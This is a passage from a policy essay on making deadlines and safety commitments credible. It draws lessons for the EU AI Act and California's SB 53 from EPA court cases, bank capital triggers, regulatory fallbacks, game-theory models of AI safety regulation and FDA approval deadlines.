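The device in this experiment worked by removing an option rather than punishing its use. The journal version, *Climate policy commitment devices* (2018), concluded that governments should invest in ways that lock the economy into carbon-free energy. For a compliance date, the equivalent is to spend early on things whose absence would excuse a delay, such as test tools, inspectors and technical standards. A developer could finish the security that its next threshold requires before it starts training the model. But the spending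 has to make the promise easier to keep. Britain spent hundreds of millions of pounds on border facilities and still postponed its import checks, because the facilities did little to reduce the burden on traders.

### Courts

American judges have twice struck down the EPA's attempts to postpone its own rules. The cases are useful because the agency wanted to reconsider the rules after a change of president and used delay to avoid enforcing them in the meantime.

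The first case concerned methane leaks from oil and gas wells. Companies had to complete an initial leak survey by 3 June 2017. Two days after that deadline, the EPA published a 90-day suspension backdated to 2 June, and it soon proposed extending the suspension to two years. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, threw out the suspension on 3 July, a month after it began (*Clean Air Council v. Pruitt*, 2017).

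The judges reasoned that delaying a rule's effective date amounts to amending or revoking it, which an agency can do only with authority from Congress and by the proper procedure. The Clean Air Act allowed a suspension of up to three months, but only if critics had raised an important objection that they could not practicably have raised earlier, and these critics could have raised theirs earlier. A dissenting judge thought that lifting a duty, unlike imposing one, had no obvious consequences for companies. The majority disagreed, comparing this to saying that forgiving a debt has no legal consequences for the debtor.

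In *Air Alliance Houston v. EPA* (2018), the D.C. Circuit reviewed the EPA's delay of safety rules for chemical plants, which the agency had written after disasters that included an explosion at a fertilizer plant in West, Texas. The EPA postponed the rules for a week, then 90 days, then 20 months. The judges held that it couldn't use a general power to set dates to escape a specific three-month limit on such delays. They also objected that the EPA had made no finding about how much time companies needed, and that the delay cut into the preparation time the agency had earlier found necessary.

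But this victory came late and didn't last. The ruling took effect in September 2018, five months before the delay would have ended anyway. The most demanding duties were not due until 2021, and EPA removed them before then, so a plant that ignored the ruling and did not prepare for them would not have missed the deadline. According to Chemical Processing's *EPA Issues New Accidental Release Rule*, the agency rescinded virtually all the controversial provisions through a separate rulemaking. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2019) noted that most of the changes affected requirements that companies did not yet have to meet.

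Judges can therefore make an agency explain a delay and follow the proper steps, but they can't make it want the rule. The EPA's 2026 proposal to delay its car limits shows this effect. According to Sidley, the agency is using a formal rulemaking and gives a reason related to compliance, which is that electric car sales have fallen short of its assumptions. In 2017 it gave little reason beyond wanting to reconsider.

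These rulings don't restrain a legislature. The EPA lost because it exceeded the powers Congress gave it, but Congress can change its own statutes. Similarly, the European Parliament and the member states moved the high-risk date with a regulation of the same legal rank as the AI Act. The EU's courts protect legitimate expectations to some extent, but they seldom stop legislators from changing a rule for the future. A court would be more useful if the Commission tried to suspend the December 2027 date on its own. Even then, an authority that can't postpone a rule may leave it unenforced, and American courts rarely order an agency to bring a case.

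### Automatic triggers in bank law

US bank law has the closest parallel to a frontier safety threshold. In the 1980s, regulators let many insolvent savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover, and the cleanup cost taxpayers more than $120 billion. Congress responded in 1991 by requiring specific actions when a bank's capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer have to, falls below set levels.

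| Bank's capital | Required response |
|---|---|
| Below 8% of assets, weighted by risk | The bank must submit a plan to rebuild capital, limit its growth and stop paying dividends |
| Below 6% of assets, weighted by risk | Regulators must add stronger measures, such as making the bank raise capital or replace its managers |
| Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | Regulators must generally take over or close the bank within 90 days |

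Other capital ratios can also trigger the first two steps. The law leaves regulators some discretion, but much less than they had before.

Banks seem to have taken the triggers seriously. The economists Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques found that banks raised their capital ratios after Congress passed the law and did not offset this by making riskier loans. Ideally, AI developers approaching a threshold would respond similarly, by doing more safety work before they reach it as well as after.

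The triggers worked much less well in the 2008 financial crisis. A 2011 review by Congress's audit office found that when banks went through the process because their capital had deteriorated and then failed, every failure cost the deposit insurance fund money. As a share of the banks' assets, the losses were about as large as at failed banks that never went through the process. The main problem was that capital is a lagging measure. A bank can make bad loans for years before it has to record the losses, so much of the damage is done by the time its capital falls below 8 percent.

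Silicon Valley Bank, an extreme case, was in the law's top category, "well capitalized", at the end of 2022 and failed the following March. Rising interest rates had reduced the value of its bonds, but its regulatory capital didn't reflect most of those losses.

Tests of AI models can lag in a similar way. Users and researchers often find better ways to draw out a model's abilities after testing ends, so a model that scores below the threshold may still be capable of crossing it. Developers could respond by setting the trigger well below the dangerous level, or by adding indicators that change earlier. The AI Act already uses one such indicator. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses systemic risk, and it requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks. Developers can estimate this figure before training starts. But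 computing power is only a rough guide to what a particular model can do, so a capability test is more relevant, even though it may come too late.

Bank law also differs from company thresholds in that Congress sets the levels and regulators have to act on them. A bank can manipulate its accounts, but it can't change the 8 percent rule when it is close to breaking it. Neither the AI Act nor California's law sets a capability level at which a developer must stop training.

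### Who controls the condition

The Commission first proposed tying the high-risk date to the readiness of standards, but legislators replaced this with a fixed date. In theory the conditional version was better, because it makes a delay an exception already stated in the promise. It also spares firms from complying with standards that don't exist.

But the people who control a condition can also delay it. Under the proposal, the Commission would have decided whether the standards were adequate, so under pressure it could have delayed the rules by demanding more of the standards. Company experts do much of the detailed work in standards bodies, and some of their employers wanted more time. A conditional date would have given those employers a reason to let the work drag on. The proposal also set latest start dates, which limited the possible delay.

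A fixed date has the opposite weakness, since nobody who is late with the standards bears the cost. A fallback rule might help. Suppose there is an even chance that the standards will be finished, that legislators would keep the date with probability 0.9 if they were, and with probability 0.1 if they weren't. The date then holds with probability

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50

Now suppose the law says that if a standard is missing six months before the date, firms may rely on its latest published draft. Missing standards would then be a weaker excuse for postponing. If legislators then had a 0.7 probability of keeping the date when standards are missing, the overall probability would rise to 0.80. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a fallback could do more than a public vow never to postpone again, because it makes the date easier to keep when legislators would otherwise move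 it.

Congress used a much harsher fallback in a 1984 law that told the EPA to write treatment standards for hundreds of hazardous wastes in stages, ending in May 1990. Any listed waste without a standard by then would be banned from landfill, so industry needed the agency to finish. By one 1985 count, the EPA had met only 14 percent of the deadlines Congress gave it, but it issued the last batch of these standards on the final day. It allowed about three more months before most of the new limits applied.

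That is one episode, and the agency had other reasons to hurry. A fallback has to be something legislators would let happen, so the AI Act could hardly copy this approach. Firms would expect legislators to back down rather than pull every high-risk system that lacks a standard from the market.

Governments can also grant more time to individual firms that have met interim milestones. The train-control law did this, though nearly every railroad qualified. Milestones also help regulators spot problems early. For example, if providers of high-risk AI systems had to register an inventory of them by the spring of 2027, legislators considering a second delay would know whether firms were waiting only for standards or had barely begun to prepare.

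### Making companies keep their own promises

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes a developer's safety framework legally binding. Its main provisions apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have over $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish and follow a framework that describes how they decide whether a model has reached a dangerous threshold and what they will do if it has. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or inform an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, and protects employees who report serious dangers.

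The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. For the smallest company with these duties, that is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in that much in less than an hour. If following a threshold meant holding back a major model for six weeks, the fine alone would give a company little reason to do it. A public finding that the company broke its commitment might do it more harm.

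A company that writes its own safety rule is well placed to interpret it in its own favor. In an early dispute over wording, reported by Fortune in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model could also act on its own for long periods.

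The law also lets a company change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer must therefore follow a threshold while it is in the framework, but can later drop it. Anthropic could have made its February 2026 revision under this law. Companies may also write vaguer frameworks, since a vague promise is harder to break. They can still make more ambitious promises in separate voluntary documents, but they must be careful not to mislead.

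*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a company that sells AI systems and chooses how much to document and how much to reduce actual harm. Customers can monitor a system after adopting it, but if switching to a rival is expensive, they have little reason to, because they couldn't act on what they found. Penalties depend on evidence, much of which the seller controls. The seller therefore produces exactly the required documentation and does too little to reduce harm.

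In the model's numerical example, the chance of harm is 60 percent if the seller does nothing. With customers locked in and no independent audits, the seller reduces it only to 37 percent. Easier switching brings it down to 27 percent, and adding independent audits brings it to zero. The exact figures mean little, but in the model audits help even when customers are locked in, because the seller can't withhold the evidence from an audit. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they use outside evaluators but doesn't give those evaluators a right of access. Its incident reports and whistleblower protections are partial substitutes.

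### When weak rules backfire

A law can also help companies keep promises to each other. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it for one use, such as medical screening. Safety increases their joint revenue, but each wants the other to pay for it.

In the simplest version, the developer brings the system to safety level β₀ and the specialist raises it to β₁. If the developer receives a share δ of the revenue, which is r for each unit of final safety, their profits are

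developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here c₀ and c₁ set the cost of safety work. The table shows the outcomes for an example in which r = 2, both costs are 1 and the companies always split revenue equally.

| Legal minimum | Developer's safety level | Final safety level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
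| 0.8 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 for the developer and 1.2 for the specialist | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

A minimum of 0.8 lowers final safety, even though it is below the 1.0 the companies would have reached without it. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.8 whatever happens, so it stops spending on safety. With a suitable minimum for each company, safety rises and both earn more than they would without regulation. Each would have liked to promise more safety work in return for the same from the other, but could not trust the other to deliver without a law requiring it.

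This bears on which AI rules can be postponed with the least harm. The EU kept its duties for general-purpose developers and delayed those for many specialists. In one of Laufer and colleagues' examples, regulating only the developer improves safety slightly, so the EU's order looks better than the reverse. If legislators weakened the duties on general-purpose models and kept mild rules for high-risk systems, they would be closer to the case in which regulation backfires. The model treats safety as a single number. It also assumes that everyone believes the rules, so it can be used to study the effects of a credible rule but not how to make a doubtful deadline credible.

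### The cost of meeting a deadline

A deadline can also be too binding. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return aims to decide most applications by a set date. The usual target is now ten months for an ordinary drug and six for a priority one.

In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that approvals bunched up just before these deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months had about five times the odds of a later safety withdrawal as drugs approved at other times. That estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 1.3 to nearly 28 times, because companies withdraw few drugs. FDA staff disputed the data. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems after approvals just before the deadline, and suggested that time pressure had cut short the final discussions.

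Difficult applications take longer, so riskier drugs might end up near the deadline even if nobody rushed. A study by Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li is less open to this objection, because it looked at informal deadlines in several countries, and the timing of these deadlines has nothing to do with a drug's risk. Approvals jumped in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays, and the drugs approved then went on to have more reports of serious side effects.

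The FDA's deadlines may still have been worthwhile, because slow approval can also do harm. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster approvals under the 1992 law saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, against at most 56,000 lost to unsafe drugs.

These deadlines applied to the people checking a product, whereas the AI Act's date applies mainly to the firms selling one. But some of the work before December 2027 also involves checking products or writing rules. Standards bodies could approve a poor standard to finish on time, and assessors could face many firms seeking certificates at once in November 2027. The same pressure could affect a developer's threshold if outside evaluators have to finish their tests before an already announced release date. It would be safer to fix the date by which testing must start and hold the release until the results are in.
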